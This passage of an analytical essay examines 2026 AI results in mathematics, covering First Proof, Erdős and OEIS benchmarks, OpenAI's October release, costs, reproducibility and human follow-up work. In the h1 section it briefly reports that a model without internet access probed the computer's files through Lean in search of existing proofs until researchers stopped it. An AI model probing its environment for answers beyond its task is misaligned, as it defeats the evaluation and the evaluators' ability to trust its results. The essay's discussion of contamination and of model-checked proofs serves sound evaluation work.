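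Others have since solved more of the problems, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. Many of the 17 were in OpenAI's October release. The total is now 25%, up from none in August, but it combines everyone's efforts, with no common budget and no count of failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate. It still shows that the 3% from September badly understates what the strongest systems could do by October.

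### Problems whose answers were already known

When a system fails to solve an open problem, nobody knows whether a solution was within reach. First Proof avoids this uncertainty by using problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, so the organizers know that each one has a proof of reasonable length.

In the first round, in February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten such problems in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI models gave confident proofs of all ten in the organizers' own trials, and two were correct. One of the two turned out to have a nearly identical proof in the literature. A sketch of the proof for another problem was in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models still couldn't complete it.

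Outside groups reported better results under looser rules. OpenAI's chief scientist initially thought that six of the company's ten answers were probably right, though mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff gave the model limited supervision and sometimes selected the best of a few attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences put the combined total for all participants at six or more of the ten problems. The organizers didn't formally grade the answers and found it hard to tell how much work people had done, so none of these totals is a success rate for an AI system.

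The organizers fixed most of this in the second round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes as a more formal benchmark. They ran four systems themselves, gave each 24 hours for ten new problems, and allowed only publicly available models. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

The best system was ProofCouncil, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and elsewhere. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes how one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it. The copy writing the proof can request ideas from a "council" of models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or have an agent run calculations. Every three rounds, a fresh critic with no memory of the earlier drafts replaces the old one. The system returns a proof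 only when a fresh critic accepts it.

ProofCouncil passed on six of the ten problems. It submitted nothing for one of the other four because OpenAI's servers kept timing out. Schmitt and colleagues leave that problem out of their analysis, which is reasonable for judging the method. Anyone relying on the system would count the missing submission as a failure, so 60% is the better figure for its reliability.

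With a single query per problem, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine remaining problems, at about $12 per attempt. ProofCouncil solved two more but spent about $350 per problem. Including failures, each solution cost about $27 with the single query and $531 with ProofCouncil. The two additional solutions cost roughly $1,500 each. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that systems sometimes cost almost $1,000 to run and still got the answer wrong.

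These prices don't include what the organizers paid the referees, experts who met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task". The fresh critic saved the referees some work by rejecting every version of an incomplete proof that the regular critic had accepted seven times. But a critic also accepted a wrong proof of another problem, and one rejected a proof that the referees later passed. With a Lean proof, the referees would not have needed to check for errors.

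*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, in *Nature*) compares the systems with top mathematicians. The comparison favors the mathematicians, because the organizers accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, so people were bound to score ten out of ten. A fairer comparison would be with mathematicians who had never seen the problems and had 24 hours to solve them.

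The third round, in October, also used ten new problems, a 24-hour limit and expert referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper about a different system, gives the official scores:

| System | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
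| Humanize, using an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege answered only five of the ten problems and got three right. Its success rate over all ten is 30%, but a mathematician would have had only two wrong answers to read, compared with seven from a system that answered everything and got three right. The scoring accounted for this by using a scale from −1 to 1 and giving Siege a zero for each problem it declined.

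ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine may well reflect rapid progress, but each round had only ten problems. The 95% interval is about 26% to 88% for six out of ten and about 55% to nearly 100% for nine out of ten, so the two overlap substantially. The second set of problems may also have been easier for AI. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the rounds.

### Problems that researchers wanted solved

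Before the second round, Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians. They asked everyone in ETH Zurich's mathematics department for problems they wanted an AI system to attempt, and a few researchers elsewhere sent some too. The team then asked everyone who had sent a problem to judge the answers.

Of the 21 ProofCouncil answers reviewed, five were complete solutions, and two more looked promising but needed further checking. Eight contained useful partial progress, and four contained no obvious errors but achieved little. The other two correctly solved an easier problem than the one the problem's owner had meant. ProofCouncil's critic couldn't detect this because it used the same interpretation of the question as the answer's author.

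Five of the 30 attempts (17%) produced confirmed full solutions, or 24% if the nine unreviewed answers are excluded. Counting all nine as failures is probably too pessimistic. At about $213 per attempt, each confirmed solution cost roughly $1,300.

The trial was less rigorous than First Proof because the team fixed bugs and changed prompts along the way, and three attempts in one run hit technical errors. Still, it comes closest to measuring what a working mathematician would want to know, because the people who chose the problems needed the answers. It also counts answers that are useful or promising but incomplete, which the other rates miss. Reviewers judged 15 of the 21 answers they reviewed to be useful, promising or complete, and they judged none of the answers that claimed to solve the problem to be mathematically false.

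### The 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October release involved far more problems than any of these tests: about 4,000 attempted, with 372 groups of results, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. Leech and colleagues note that by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved, while another 27% were solved in special cases. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

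- Any result: 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%.
- A full solution: about 234 out of 4,000, or 5.9%.
- A result with a complete Lean proof: about 156 out of 4,000, or 3.9%.

The middle figure is the fairest estimate of how often the model solved a problem. It depends on OpenAI's own judgment of what counts as a full solution, and many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof. The last figure is the best supported, but it understates the model's success rate because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs after the release.

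With 4,000 problems, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs only from about 8.4% to 10.2%, so chance matters very little. The uncertainty is about what OpenAI counted. For example, if some groups answered several of the original problems at once, the true rate would be higher. There were only 722 manuscripts, so the rate couldn't exceed about 18% unless single manuscripts answered more than one problem.

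OpenAI disclosed more than it had for earlier results. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The prompts are public only for those ten. A count of attempted problems doesn't show how hard the roughly 3,600 failures were, so it's difficult to say whether the 9.3% success rate is high or low.

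The computing estimate appears to leave out failures, as the OEIS costs do. Each result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the model used about 32 hours for every result and 51 hours for every full solution. A full solution would then have cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Failures probably took longer than successes, as they did in the OEIS test, so the real cost may have been higher. The average is also a poor guide to the most famous October result, on the zeros of the zeta function, which OpenAI said had not come from its standard procedure.

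Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which they cite a post by Elliot Glazer. The difference is more likely due to a different set of problems than to a much worse model. The two rates can be compared only if OpenAI chose the problems in a similar way, spent a similar amount on each and defined success in the same way.

### Why the rates differ so much

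Three models took both of Epoch's tests, and their results show how much the choice of problems matters. On the 100 OEIS conjectures, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43% with a budget of $200 per problem, and GPT-5.5 solved 26% with $50. None of them solved any of Bloom's 68 problems, even with $300 per problem. Both tests required Lean proofs and gave the models similar tools, so most of the difference must come from the problems.

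Bloom's problems are harder than the OEIS conjectures partly because mathematicians have worked on them for decades and solved the easier ones. Few people had worked on the OEIS conjectures, and many had never been seriously attempted. Consistent with this, AlphaProof Nexus solved 9% of the OEIS conjectures but only nine of the 353 formal statements about Erdős problems that it tried, or 2.5%.

Another advantage of the First Proof problems is that each came from finished research, so a fairly short proof was certain to exist. For an open problem, the shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages or need an idea that nobody has had yet.

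Spending more raises the success rate, but less than one might expect. In the OEIS test, the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. On the Erdős problems, Astra solved five instead of two with about ten times the spending, a gain of about four percentage points. A company working on hard problems will usually raise its success rate more by choosing easier ones than by spending more.

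Requiring Lean proofs also lowers the scores. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on a theorem that Mathlib lacks. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it required formalizing one deep earlier result from scratch. Astra scored 70% in First Proof's third round, where it could write in prose, and 3% on Bloom's list. Some of that gap comes from differences between the problems, but nobody has yet tested the same model on the same hard problems with and without Lean to find out how much.

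The table below gives the best result from each test. The last column includes the cost of failed attempts, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Test and best system | Problems attempted | Limit per problem | Solved | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems listed as open, Aletheia | 700 | — | 5 apparently new, 8 found in the literature | 0.7% for new solutions | — |
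| First Proof round one, organizers' own trials | 10 solved but unpublished | — | 2 | 20% | — |
| First Proof round two, ProofCouncil | 10 solved but unpublished | 24 hours | 6 | 60% | About $530 |
| Researchers' own open problems, ProofCouncil | 30 | Up to 24 hours | 5 confirmed | At least 17% | About $1,300 |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 little-studied conjectures | $50 | 147 | 30% | Up to $127 |
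| OEIS Open subset, Claude Fable 5 | 100 little-studied conjectures | $200 | 44 | 44% | Up to $455 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | $300 | 2 | 3% | About $10,000 |
| OpenAI's October release, internal model | About 4,000 | — | About 234 in full | 5.9% | Very roughly $1,700 to $17,000 |
| First Proof round three, ProofCouncil | 10 solved but unpublished | 24 hours | 9 | 90% | — |

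## Can anyone else get the same result?

Most of these success rates come from one attempt at each problem, so they don't show whether a system that solved a problem once would solve it again, or whether anyone outside the company could get the same result. "Reproducing" an AI result can mean four different things.

| What someone does | What a success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
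| Rechecks the proof | The theorem is true | Whether the system would find a proof again |
| Reruns the same system on the same problem | The first success wasn't a rare stroke of luck | Whether people without that system can do it |
| Solves the same problem with another system | The result doesn't depend on one model or harness | Whether either system can solve other problems |
| Solves new problems of the same kind | The ability extends beyond the announced example | How far it extends |

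Rechecking is the easiest of these four, and the Riemann hypothesis result passed a recheck within a day. A mathematician with a new problem will care more about the other three, but there is much less evidence for them.

### Running the same system again

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge. In an attempt that lasts fifteen hours, an early difference can determine which approach the model takes. One success therefore shows that the system can solve the problem, but not how often it would.

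Adamczewski and Bloom have the best public data on this. The data come from attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total, in which GPT-6 Astra solved five of their 68 Erdős conjectures. The table shows how often it succeeded on each.

| Problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Graphs that are close enough to bipartite need at most three colors | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
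| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of numbers must involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 1 | Numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit into a smaller range than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 548 | A graph with enough lines contains every tree (a connected graph without loops) of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 occurs as a growth rate in a classic question about graphs that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |

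Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%, but that average fits almost none of the individual problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts. If every attempt on every problem had a 7% chance of success, the probability of that would be about one in seven million. Astra could solve problems 74 and 126 more or less reliably, and it had little or no chance on most of the others.

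Problems 548 and 571 lie in between. Suppose that Astra's true chance on such a problem is one in three per attempt. The chances of at least one success in three attempts, and of three successes in three, are

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 4\%.$$

If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, a company that made three attempts would probably have a theorem to announce, but anyone who required three successes in a row would almost always call the result irreproducible. An outsider who tried once would fail two times out of three, so that failure would be no reason to doubt the company. One success in three attempts is also very weak evidence about the true chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%.

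The same arithmetic applies to the failures. Three failed attempts are weak evidence about any single conjecture, because even with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, all three would fail 30% of the time. The 172 failures together are much stronger evidence. If Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt on just three of the 56 conjectures, the nine or so attempts on them would all have failed only about 3% of the time. Very few of the remaining conjectures can therefore have been as accessible to this version of Astra as problem 548 was.

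Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these were not strict repetitions. They varied the budget and the agent's configuration, tried some conjectures more often than others, and left out attempts cut short by technical faults. Budgets matter a lot. The cheapest solution of problem 74 took five hours and the most expensive took 19, and with a $100 limit, four of the six successes would have been failures.

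An AI can have a low success rate on a problem even when the proof is short and simple. Astra failed in two attempts out of three to prove Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, yet Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof it found as surprisingly short and elegant. The proof works by counting orderings of a graph's points in two ways.

### When a second run gives a different proof

Running Astra again often gave a different proof, whereas repeating a calculation should give the same number. The table's counts of distinct arguments come from what Adamczewski and Bloom call a superficial first look. They expect a proper judgment to take time, since mathematicians can disagree about when two proofs are the same.

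For problem 126, Astra's three arguments prove different theorems. The number of primes grows at least as fast as $n^{1/8}$ in the first, $n^{1/3}$ in the second and $n^{1/2}$ in the third, where $n$ is the size of the set. All three beat the $\log n$ that Erdős asked about, but the last is much stronger. For a set of a million numbers, the second bound is 100 and the third is 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Someone who stopped after one success could have ended up with the weakest bound.

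This variety is also some evidence against recall, because a model that had memorized one proof would probably have kept producing it. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, but that could mean there is one natural way to disprove it.

### The same model in a simpler harness

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus searches for a proof by keeping a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps in them. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches, other models rank them by how promising they look, and the highest-ranked ones are more likely to get further work. A specialized prover called AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the final check.

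Moalla and colleagues at Meta tested whether all of this was necessary. In their harness, h1, one model edits one Lean file, and Lean reports errors after each edit. Whenever the final check rejects a proof, another model call summarizes the attempt, and work continues from the same file with that summary. The harness includes no instructions for dividing up the problem.

They ran h1 16 times on each of six Erdős problems (some of them parts or variants of a numbered problem) for which DeepMind had published individual results. Like DeepMind, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison is mostly between harnesses. Averaged over the six problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 72% for the full AlphaProof Nexus and 36% for DeepMind's simpler, single-agent version.

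The average hides one large difference. On problem 125, a question about the density of a set of numbers, AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in five of its ten attempts, while all 16 h1 attempts ended when Lean took too long to respond and h1 couldn't recover. Gemini might have found the argument in a harness that handled timeouts better, but anyone relying on h1 would still have had no proof, so the figure that includes these failures is the right one for judging reliability.

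On the other five problems, h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for AlphaProof Nexus. Both averages exclude failed searches, because DeepMind didn't publish their cost. Including them raises h1's average to $138 per search. DeepMind's figure also excludes the cost of running AlphaProof, so the real difference may be larger.

This is a fairly good reproduction. A team at another company started from DeepMind's released problem files, removed the proofs and withheld the answer wherever the model had to decide whether a conjecture was true. The model had no internet access, but it tried to explore the computer's files through Lean until the team told it there was nothing there to find. If those files had contained a published proof, the exercise would have been worthless.

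The team chose six problems that DeepMind had already solved, so h1's 69% is very weak evidence of how it would do on an unsolved problem. Six problems is also a small sample, and one software fault changed which system looked better.

Elaborate harnesses sometimes help. One test used a long-known theorem about groups of permutations. A system called MerLean split the proof into 32 parts and finished it in a little over three hours. The simpler harness, h1, failed eleven times with the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, at a total cost of about $6,000. It succeeded after the team switched to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so in this case a better model made up for the simpler harness.

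### Newer models on the same conjectures

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, where AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44, but the two attempts used different models as well as different harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February 2026, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May.

Spending doesn't seem to explain the difference. DeepMind's researchers told Adamczewski that each solved conjecture cost roughly $10 on average and up to about $50 for the hardest, which is close to what Claude's successes cost. Since h1 did about as well as AlphaProof Nexus when both used the same model, the most likely explanation for Claude's higher total is three months of progress in the models. This is still a guess, because nobody has run Claude Opus 4.8 inside DeepMind's harness.

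At least 103 of Claude's 147 solutions must be to conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had not solved. They therefore count as new problems of the same kind, and they are the strongest evidence so far that the ability extends beyond one company's list of successes. The models couldn't have learned DeepMind's proofs either, because their training data ended before DeepMind published them. (DeepMind's paper reports 44 solutions, but its public repository contains only 38 of the proofs, so outsiders can't recheck all of them.)

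The ability carries over much less well to harder or more varied problems. Moalla and colleagues also ran their system on 236 targets that DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection listed as open. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight, or about 3%. These included a conjecture about quantum states shared among nine parties and two about graphs, so the successes spanned more than one area of mathematics. For the two about graphs, the team first had to repair a faulty formal statement.

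### Two proofs of Valiant's conjecture

A company can reproduce a result without setting out to. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved Valiant's conjecture on 23 November, in effect confirming that more than one system could do it. The strength of this evidence depends on how independently the two companies worked.

The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP for short. VP is the class of polynomials that are quick to compute, such as the determinant, and VNP is a class that includes both VP and the permanent. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether P equals NP, which is still open.

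*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, but the paper names Claude as its only author. OpenAI's paper followed Anthropic's by 3 hours and 47 minutes, with about 440,000 lines of Lean by the count in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reports that Lean verified both proofs.

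OpenAI probably had most of its proof before Anthropic's paper was available to work from. The paper came out only four hours before OpenAI's proof. AI systems now write Lean very fast, but even at the rate of Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem (13 million lines in 11 days, or roughly 49,000 an hour), OpenAI's 440,000 lines would have taken about nine hours.

The different exponents in the two theorems are better evidence against copying than the timing is, because OpenAI published second and has the weaker result.

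The methods overlap, however. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes how Anthropic's argument uses a tool based on Volker Strassen's work to split the problem into two cases. It settles one using the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows or columns, and the other using diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Aaronson, who had only begun to read the papers, thought that both proofs first compress the problem in some difficult way and then finish by diagonalization. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, likewise reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

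This is what one would expect from two systems that were trained on the same literature and worked separately. They probably found their proofs without copying each other, but their successes are not statistically independent. Both companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics, so a problem that one model can solve, the other can probably solve too. If the necessary ideas were already in print and only had to be combined, both systems could succeed here and both fail on a problem that needs a new idea.

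The specialists had not found such a combination in nearly fifty years. Researchers had placed much of their hope in Geometric Complexity Theory, a program that uses advanced algebraic geometry. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it.

### Other matching results

An earlier match makes coincidence less likely, even given how many problems the companies try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October both companies announced that their models had disproved it. At least one company may have timed its announcement to coincide with the other's, so the shared date is little evidence of when either system found its argument.

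Here the second result also adds confidence in the theorem. For Valiant's conjecture, the Lean proofs already settle the mathematics, but for the Exponential Time Hypothesis there are gaps between the Lean code and the papers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and copies of the models that had written the Lean proof reviewed it. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, but a copy of a model may misread a statement in the same way as the original. Agreement from another company's system is a better check, though it doesn't replace a person reading the statement.

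Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an example from July involving people outside the companies. An MIT doctoral student and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways to prove the same result. This suggests that success didn't depend on one person's way of prompting. It is much weaker evidence of independent discovery, because the key idea may have come from the model both times.

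### What stops outsiders from trying

Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a published Lean proof. To rerun the search that found it, they would also need the model, which they can't get for the most famous results. Wright (2026) reports in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Both proofs of Valiant's conjecture are so recent that outsiders have had little time to try other models on the problem.

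Releasing the model later doesn't fully solve this problem. Adamczewski and Bloom published their harness and formal statements, so others can repeat their test with the public version of Astra, but their results came from a pre-release version. If the public version did better or worse on problem 548, nobody could tell whether the model had changed or the difference was due to chance. Finding out would take many more attempts, at several hundred dollars each.

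Missing prompts are another obstacle. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of OpenAI's October results, and the h1 experiments suggest that the choice of prompt matters. On the six Erdős problems, with a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts.

The detailed prompts contained no mathematical hints about those problems. They explained the tools and the rules for a valid proof, and told the model not to give up because a problem was open. They also mentioned George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics as a student after mistaking them for homework. The model that wrote the summaries was told to leave out any claim that a problem was too hard. An outsider who used the same model with a short prompt could easily fail and wrongly conclude that the original success was a fluke.

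The last obstacle, contamination, gets worse with time because published proofs can enter the training data of later models. This has already started to affect the integer sequences. By the time Adamczewski collected data on them, the encyclopedia's entries had begun to cite DeepMind's solutions.

News of a result can make it easier to reproduce, even without the proof. Before July, someone working on the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If a model's training data includes the news, that choice is already settled. Moalla and colleagues were therefore right to withhold the answers as well as the proofs, and to prefer models older than the solutions where they could. They add that a model's release date can't show exactly what its training data included.

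People can cleanly reproduce a particular discovery only for a limited time, because they need a model whose training ended before the result became public, and companies eventually withdraw their old models. Open-weight models avoid that problem because anyone can download and keep them, but they are some months behind the best models.

Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing newer models only on the conjectures that were still unsolved when the last of those models finished training. Of their 68 conjectures, 17 had been solved by 29 October, which leaves 51 for a model trained after that date. The list gets harder as it shrinks, because the problems that AI can solve are removed. A lower score on those 51 would not mean that the new model was worse.

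## Do other people use and extend the results?

Mathematicians rarely need to repeat a successful search, but they do need to build on what it found. Some of the AI results of 2026 have already led to a good deal of follow-up work, meaning work by others that explains, simplifies, extends or applies a result. The best example is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which prompted four mathematicians to disprove another famous conjecture in the same month. It is too early to tell whether most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October will lead to similar work.

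### What follow-up work looks like

| Kind of follow-up | What other people gain | An earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable exposition | An argument they can learn and check | Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and several teams then wrote long accounts that filled in the details |
| Simpler proof | Less to read, and a clearer idea of which steps matter | Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem by computer in 1976, and four other mathematicians found a simpler computer proof in 1997 |
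| Entry into Mathlib | A theorem that later Lean proofs can cite | Volunteers who completed a Lean challenge from Peter Scholze in 2022 moved parts of the groundwork into the library |
| Extension | A stronger or different theorem | Wiles proved part of the modularity conjecture to get Fermat's Last Theorem, and four others had proved the rest by 2001 |
| Application | A use outside the original problem | The RSA encryption method of 1977 relies on a theorem that Euler proved in the 18th century |

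The Perelman and four color examples come from *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who works with AI and Lean.

Citations come slowly because an author has to understand a result, find a use for it and write a paper, which a journal may then take more than a year to publish. Preprints and AI both shorten the wait. Jin and colleagues found that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. But an author who cites a result quickly may not have read the proof.

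Within a few months, one can reasonably judge whether experts have explained a result and whether anyone has used it to prove something new. It takes much longer to learn whether a method has become a standard tool.

It also matters who extends a result, because an extension by outsiders shows that the result is usable without its makers' help. An extension by the company's own model is further evidence about the model. The cases below are among the most famous of the year, so they have had far more attention than a typical AI-written manuscript will get.

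### The unit distance conjecture

At OpenAI, Lijie Chen obtained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture from an internal model in May, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it. Nine mathematicians from outside the company then rewrote the argument. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a complete proof that is shorter and somewhat more general than the model's.

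The idea comes from Erdős's own construction, which places the points on a square grid. Two grid points that are $a$ columns and $b$ rows apart lie at distance $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and some whole numbers are a sum of two squares in more than one way, such as $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$. If you shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has 16 others exactly one unit away. As the grid grew, Erdős chose numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways than 65 is, but the number of unit distances still rose only slightly faster than the number of points.

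OpenAI's model replaced the whole numbers with number fields, which are larger number systems built by adding roots of polynomials. The elements it used form a grid in a space of many dimensions. Projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives a set of points, and the construction works if many pairs of these points are exactly 1 apart. This requires number fields of increasingly high degree whose grids don't become too sparse. A method that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s supplies them.

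People simplified the model's choice of number fields. The model had used many different primes once each. After reading its proof, Will Sawin realized that using one prime repeatedly would be enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler family of fields. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, because a stronger tool was already in the literature.

Their simplified proof gives more than $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances with $\delta$ about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is enough to disprove the conjecture but is a very small gain. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached $\delta = 0.014$. Ignoring constant factors, $n^\delta$ reaches 10 when $n$ is about $10^{71}$ with Sawin's exponent, whereas the earlier exponent requires an $n$ with about 16 trillion trillion trillion digits. The best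 known upper bound is still $n^{4/3}$, so a large gap remains between the two bounds.

The most important follow-up concerns a different problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them in pairs gives 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős conjectured that for any large set of $n$ numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to $n^2$. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts stay below $n^{2-c}$ for a fixed positive $c$. By their rough estimate, $c$ is at least 0.00000087. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

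Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number fields of high degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were almost entirely their own. The number fields they needed had been in the literature for decades. The AI proof gave them a good reason to think that known tools would work on problems of this kind, where most experts had probably expected the conjectures to be true, rather than a finished method. That is a smaller contribution than a new theory, but human papers often influence later work in the same way.

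Other papers soon followed. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026), whose authors include Carl Schildkraut from the previous team, treated variants that mix sums, products and shifts. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) described an agent that disproved the conjecture again and whose proofs the author checked by hand. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so it can't have learned the May disproof in training, but the agent might have found the disproof online if it could search the web.

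Tao published an exposition, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on 3 July. Later that month, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) addressed how far $n$ points, each on its own line, can stay from one another's lines. Its author had started from the idea of using high-degree number fields for this problem too.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported a slightly weaker disproof by Claude Mythos within days, according to Shurui Liu's history of AI mathematics. Alpöge also wrote a one-page argument that disproves the conjecture as Erdős originally worded it in 1946. It uses much more elementary tools but gives a smaller gain. A project in Lean's package registry contains a formal proof of his argument. But most of the work that explained or extended OpenAI's disproof came from mathematicians outside the AI companies, who almost immediately had a version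 they could work with.

### The zero-free strip

The zeta function theorem that OpenAI released on 6 October also led to further work, but a stronger theorem superseded most of that work within seven weeks. OpenAI's theorem rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, so the usual estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is off by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly $\sqrt{x}$.

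By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had already identified one outside follow-up paper. Four other papers in OpenAI's release also cited the theorem, but they came from the same company's model, so they are poor evidence that other people could use it.

Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, lowered the bound from 0.875 to about 0.874957 in a paper dated just four days after the release. OpenAI's argument contains a parameter $\ell$, and the bound it gives is

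$$\frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4}.$$

The model's proof used $\ell = 1/6$, which gives exactly 7/8. A larger $\ell$ gives a better bound but makes other terms in the argument harder to control. Baiying Liu found that $\ell$ could rise to about 0.16684, and proved that the same estimates can't do better. The gain is tiny, but the proof of its limit is useful because anyone hoping to get down to 1/2 now knows they need stronger estimates or another method. OpenAI's Codex helped search for the improvement, Claude helped check it, and the paper came with a Lean proof. Probably few human-written theorems of this difficulty have been extended so quickly.

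A second October paper, *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also refined the argument, but its bound stayed above 0.87.

*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) applied the 7/8 theorem to a related problem. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this constant, Λ, is at most 0, and the best proved upper bound was 0.2. The theorem, combined with new calculations, lowers it to 0.13963. The paper treats the theorem as an assumption because nobody had examined OpenAI's proof or its Lean code for the paper. A citation count would include this paper, although it doesn't help anyone understand the proof.

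Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, set out in November to write a shorter, more readable proof than the one in OpenAI's 199-page paper. Ji worked with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, and used an existing estimate from the literature instead of deriving one. The resulting bound, 599/600, is much weaker than OpenAI's, but it still rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width, which nobody had done before October.

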